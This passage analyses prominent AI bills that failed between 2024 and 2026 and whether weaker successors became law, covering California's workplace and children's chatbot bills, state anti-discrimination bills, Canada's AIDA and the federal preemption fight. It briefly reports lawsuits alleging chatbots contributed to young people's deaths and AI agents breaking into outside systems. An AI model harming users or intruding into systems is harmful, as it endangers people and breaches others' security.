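SB 1047 is the best-known AI bill to fail, partly because a law followed it. To see how often that happens, we also need to count failed bills that weren't followed by a law. The table lists nine prominent AI bills that a governor vetoed or a legislature dropped between May 2024 and November 2026, including two in Congress and one in Canada. It leaves out the frontier bills already described. Choosing prominent bills biases the sample, since a bill that gets attention is more likely to get another try. Most of the thousand or more AI bills that state legislators introduce each year die without much notice.

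| Failed bill | How it failed | Next attempt | Duties kept or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 7, on software that manages workers | Veto, October 2025 | SB 947, signed September 30, 2026; starts July 2027 | Human review kept; advance notice dropped |
| California AB 1064, on children's chatbots | Veto, October 2025 | SB 1119, signed September 10, 2026; main duties start July 2027 | Near-ban weakened; time limits and audits added |
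| Texas HB 1709, on discrimination by AI | No vote, spring 2025 | HB 149, signed June 2025; in force since January 2026 | Duty of care dropped; ban on intentional discrimination |
| Connecticut SB 2 of 2024, on discrimination by AI | No House vote, May 2024 | A milder SB 2 stalled in the House in 2025 | None enacted at that attempt |
| Virginia HB 2094, on discrimination by AI | Veto, March 2025 | None known to have passed | All lost |
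| New York's AI warning bill | Veto, November 2026 | None yet | All lost so far |
| Federal AI safety board bill | Blocked, September 2026 | None yet | All lost so far |
| Federal ban on state AI laws | Senate vote of 99 to 1, July 2025 | An attempt to add it to the annual defence bill failed in December 2025 | Later drafts add federal rules |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | End of the parliamentary session, January 2025 | None known to have passed | All lost |

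Three of the nine bills had a successor that became law at the next attempt. The Texas law and the California law on managing workers were clearly weaker than the bills they replaced. The chatbot law was weaker in its central rule but covered much more. Including SB 1047, whose successor SB 53 became law, four of ten bills had enacted successors, three of them clearly weaker. Two of the ten failed in the autumn of 2026 and have had little time to be reintroduced, so it is fairer to exclude them and count four out of eight. This count would miss a bill that passed on its third try.

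Three of the four successor bills that became law are Californian, and Newsom signed each within a year of vetoing the original. In the bargaining models' terms, the chance of breakdown under Newsom was low, at least for prominent AI bills. A legislator who noticed this had good reason to start with a strong bill, because a veto would probably delay a law by only a year. The pattern is much weaker evidence about other governors, including Newsom's successor.

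### Software that manages workers

SB 7, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, dealt with software that scores workers, assigns their tasks or recommends whom to fire. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, gives the example of a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans. The system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and some lost their bonuses as a result.

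In his veto message, Newsom agreed that such software can harm workers. But he objected that the bill would make businesses give notice of "even the most innocuous tools" and stop them from using customer ratings as the main basis for decisions. He also thought upcoming rules from the state's privacy agency partly covered the problem, according to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025).

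McNerney introduced SB 947 the next year. The table compares its final text, from GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), with descriptions of SB 7 by the committee and the law firm Fisher Phillips.

| Duty in SB 7 | SB 947 as signed | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Tell workers before using the software | No such duty | Dropped |
| Tell job applicants about the software | No such duty | Dropped |
| Do not use customer ratings as the only or main basis for a decision | No such duty | Dropped |
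| Do not use the software to predict workers' behaviour | Do not predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it | Weakened |
| Do not infer characteristics such as religion | Same duty | Kept |
| Do not rely solely on the software to discipline or fire someone | Same duty, and the employer must ignore results that a person cannot confirm | Kept, with an extra duty |

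McNerney removed the advance notices and the rule on customer ratings, and Newsom signed the bill, SB 947. His veto message was a much better guide to what he would sign than his message on SB 1047 had been. SB 947 fits Cameron's account of sequential bargaining well.

Still, the bill lost more than Newsom had asked for. The June 2026 version of SB 947 protected independent contractors and banned employers from predicting workers' behaviour in order to make decisions about them, but the version that passed did neither. The loss of the contractor protections matters to Uber and Lyft, which had opposed the bill, because many of their drivers are contractors. The June version also gave workers a copy of the data behind a decision to fire them, while the final law gives them only a description of the data.

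A group of business associations complained that SB 947 undid many of the amendments that SB 7's sponsor had already accepted. If they are right, the sponsor did more than narrow the vetoed bill. He made the changes the governor had asked for, but he also reopened some other points and then lost several of them.

Other laws signed in 2026 cover some of what SB 947 lacks. Merchant (2026) reports in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that one of them bans the use of AI to monitor or predict workers' emotional states. Comparing only SB 7 and SB 947 would therefore slightly overstate the dilution.

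It is hard to say whether the veto helped, since Newsom would probably have signed something like SB 947 in 2025. Fear of AI's effect on jobs also became a bigger political issue in the meantime. In May 2026 Newsom ordered the state to prepare workers and businesses for disruption from AI, according to Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The president of the union federation that sponsored SB 947 welcomed the new laws but said that workers "must continue to push" for more.

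### Chatbots for children

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit conversation. Newsom vetoed it because companies can rarely rule out such behaviour completely, which made the bill close to a ban. The same autumn he signed SB 243, a milder law requiring break reminders and a plan for responding to users who mention suicide. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) quotes his promise to build on SB 243 and "develop a bill next year".

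SB 243 is a good test of lock-in because California passed this weak law just as Newsom vetoed a stronger bill on the same subject. The law did not satisfy legislators, who took up chatbots again in 2026. The Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 to 0, and Newsom signed it eleven months after the veto. *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, 2026) described the bill and a companion measure as strengthening the existing safeguards.

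SB 1119 lets companies offer chatbots to children if they take "reasonable measures" to prevent the harms AB 1064 covered. A company that takes such measures but fails to prevent harm may therefore have obeyed the law, whereas AB 1064 would have barred it from offering the chatbot to children. SB 1119 is otherwise broad. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot. By default, children can use a chatbot for an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. Chatbots may not express romantic interest in a child or claim to be conscious. Outside audits start by 2029, although companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032.

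SB 1119 became weaker in its last two months, mainly in its enforcement. The early July version required annual audits and let families claim punitive damages, while the final law requires audits every two years in most cases and lets families recover only for actual harm. The law is also slightly weaker than SB 243 on minimum damages. SB 243 let an injured user claim at least $1,000 for each violation, but SB 1119 replaces that law's special rules for children with its own, which set no minimum. As with the state privacy laws, legislators found it easier to add duties than to strengthen enforcement.

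Threats of ballot measures had pushed California into passing privacy laws, and one may have helped here too. In early 2026 AB 1064's sponsor, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. Other child safety groups objected to its content and the process, and Common Sense Media and OpenAI dropped it. SB 1119 built on the measure's framework.

Business groups preferred a bill to a ballot measure. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a coalition of them opposed SB 1119 unless the legislature amended it, but called it "an important step in the right direction" and praised it for keeping the debate in the legislature, where everyone could take part.

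But the threat of a ballot measure was weaker than in 2018. Alastair Mactaggart's privacy measure was ready for the ballot and came with a deadline, while this one collapsed before legislators voted. One of the companies it would regulate had also helped write it. The measure probably did more to supply text, and to show that a large developer could accept it, than to frighten the industry.

Lawsuits kept the subject in the news. Several families sued OpenAI and Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, alleging that chatbots had contributed to young people's deaths. Lawmakers named SB 1119 "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16. A photograph in Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media, AI Chatbot* (2026) shows his mother sitting beside Bauer-Kahan at an event on the day Newsom signed the bill.

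The Raine family's lawsuit was already public in August 2025, so it can't by itself explain why Newsom vetoed AB 1064 that October and signed SB 1119 a year later. The lawsuits may have mattered more by changing what companies did. Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18, and OpenAI added parental controls. Companies that have already made such changes have less reason to fight a law that requires them.

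### Bills against discrimination by AI

The bills in Connecticut, Virginia and Texas had much the same design. Each would have required companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or approves loans, to take reasonable care to prevent it from discriminating.

The first of these bills was Connecticut's SB 2, from State Senator James Maroney. It passed the Senate by 24 to 12 in April 2024, but Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it and the House never voted. Maroney tried again in 2025 with a milder version, which passed the Senate by 32 to 4. The concessions won over many senators, as the bargaining models would predict, but the Senate had already passed the stricter version. Lamont was still opposed, and the House again did not vote.

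In March 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed HB 2094, arguing that it would drive away jobs and investment and that laws against discrimination already applied. He rejected the whole approach, which left sponsors little to bargain over, whereas in his veto message on SB 7 Newsom told the sponsor which provisions to remove. Virginia's sponsors could still wait for a new governor, because the state does not allow governors to serve two terms in a row. Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, replaced Youngkin in January 2026, but no successor to the bill is known to have become law in her first year, so a change of governor is evidently not always enough to revive a bill quickly.

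In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione filed HB 1709 in December 2024 and had replaced it by March 2025 with a narrower bill, HB 149, which became law that June. HB 149 drops the original bill's duty of care. It bans companies from developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect is not enough to prove intent under the law. That leaves out most of the problem the original bill addressed, because hiring software usually discriminates by accident, after learning from biased data. The state attorney general enforces the law, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation.

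The sponsor of HB 1709 introduced HB 149 in the same session, before any committee or governor had formally rejected the earlier bill. He could learn what would pass from the reaction to his first draft, without losing a year to a defeat. This resembles the bargaining model in which a president's veto threat lets Congress pass an acceptable bill the first time. In this case, the process weakened the bill's duties at least as much as a veto would have.

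### Colorado passed its bill first

In May 2024, the same month Connecticut's first bill died, Colorado enacted a very similar one. Governor Jared Polis signed it but told legislators he had reservations and wanted them to improve it before it took effect. They postponed its start date from February to June 2026 and have since revised the law.

Colorado's bill became law, unlike Connecticut's, but the state then postponed the compliance date and changed the rules. The governor's doubts and the industry's opposition continued after he signed it. Something similar might have happened in California if SB 1047 had become law, so we shouldn't assume that everything in a vetoed bill would have survived if the governor had signed it.

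Passing the law did change the bargaining, though. Opponents in Connecticut only had to prevent a vote, while Colorado's law would take effect unless the legislature acted, so its opponents had to assemble a majority and its supporters could ask for something in return. The delay also gave opponents elsewhere an example of a state reconsidering its own law.

### Failures with no successor yet

Modest AI bills can also fail. In 2026, New York's legislature almost unanimously passed a bill requiring generative AI systems to display a notice that their output "may be inaccurate", as ChatGPT and some others already do. Two legislators had introduced it after Meta's AI generated false sexual harassment allegations against several lawmakers, including both of them. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed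 the bill on November 20, 2026.

Hochul objected that the bill covered every generative system "regardless of context", including those that produce art or fiction, and so might violate the right to free speech. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had made a similar argument, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied her on the bill. Her objection suggests an obvious compromise, such as an exemption for creative works, and Clyde Vanel, a sponsor, hopes to agree on one next year. This bill therefore has a better chance of returning than Virginia's did. But Vanel thought he had already worked out flexible wording with the industry, so he may not know which change would be enough.

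Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was far broader. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of a larger bill that also reformed privacy law. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm and of biased results. Critics complained that the act left too much to later regulations, including which systems counted as high-impact. It was still in committee in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his plan to resign and Parliament's session ended, killing all unfinished government bills.

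The act died because of a political crisis unrelated to AI, and the Liberal party stayed in power after the election that April. Parliament had not voted the act down, so the new government could have reintroduced it. Instead Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said the country would put less emphasis on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. In the meantime, companies could sign a voluntary code on generative AI published by the government in 2023. Canada is the clearest case here of breakdown, and the main cause seems to have been a change in priorities, since there was no defeat for the government to learn from.

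### The ban on state AI laws

Opponents of regulation also retry their failed bills. In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the provision, after a late compromise to shorten it failed.

Supporters of the ban tried to add it to the annual defence bill a few months later and failed again. On December 11, 2025, President Trump then signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered a problem. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025) points out that only Congress has the authority to override state laws, so the order could threaten states but could not override their laws as the failed ban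 would have. The order exempted state laws on child safety, which probably protects SB 1119 but not SB 947.

ABC News reported that by June 2026 there was no sign that the administration had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money from one. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored Illinois's audit law, told a reporter who asked about Trump's threat that "we're pretty independent". The order may still have discouraged some states, as Brennen suspects. Her reply doesn't rule that out, because a cautious legislator would be less likely to talk to a reporter about it.

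Meanwhile the administration urged Congress to override state AI laws that conflicted with its approach, and to pass national rules on subjects such as child protection. A bipartisan House draft drew heavy criticism from both parties in June. By September senators were negotiating a draft that would override state AI laws but offer much more in exchange, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. The Senate draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court.

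The 2025 ban offered no federal safety rules in return for taking power from the states, while the Senate draft offers quite strict ones. Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban in the Senate, was one of the three senators leading the talks. The added rules look like a concession after the ban's defeat, and the lopsided vote probably showed supporters that a ban without such rules could not pass. But AI agents also broke into outside systems over the summer, which would have increased demand for federal rules whether or not the ban had failed.

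Congress has had no more success with separate safety bills. In September 2026, opponents blocked a bill to create a federal AI safety board. The Senate draft might include some of the board's functions, but negotiators had published no text, so it is too early to call the draft a successor.

### How a weak federal law could become a ceiling

A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. For AI, the difference matters even to people in states that have no AI law. Suppose Illinois's rules for frontier developers rate 4 for strictness, California's rate 3 and most states have none. Because the same few companies have to satisfy Illinois, the national standard is effectively about 4. A federal floor at 2 would change almost nothing. A federal ceiling at 2 would lower the standard from 4 to 2, although it would look like an improvement in most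 states. The 2025 ban was the extreme case because it amounted to a ceiling at 0.

A strict ceiling can also become weak over time. Suppose Congress sets it at 6, and the states would have reached only 5 next year but 8 in five years. The federal law would protect people better at first but worse later. States can amend their laws every year, and California and Illinois have done so quickly, while Congress took forty years to strengthen its law on toxic chemicals. If AI continues to improve as fast as it has, rules that are strict today may be inadequate long before Congress revisits them.

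The Senate draft shows why this is a hard choice for supporters of AI safety. It would bring back something close to SB 1047's limit on releasing dangerous models, which no state has managed to restore. But its effect would depend on how willing officials were to block models, and in September negotiators were still discussing how much power to give them. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers must work with government experts to test models. States regulated chemicals themselves when the EPA seldom did, but they could not do the same for AI if a later administration stopped blocking or testing models.

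The override could also cover more than the federal rules do. A law about catastrophic risk that cancelled every state AI law would remove SB 947's human review of dismissals without replacing it. Congress could avoid this by overriding only state laws on the risks it regulates. It could also let the override expire after a few years. An expiry date ended the assault weapons ban, but an expiry date on the override would help supporters of strict rules, because the industry would need a new majority in Congress to keep blocking state laws.

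Once Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, supporters of a federal override will need Democratic votes and will probably have to accept stricter rules to get them.
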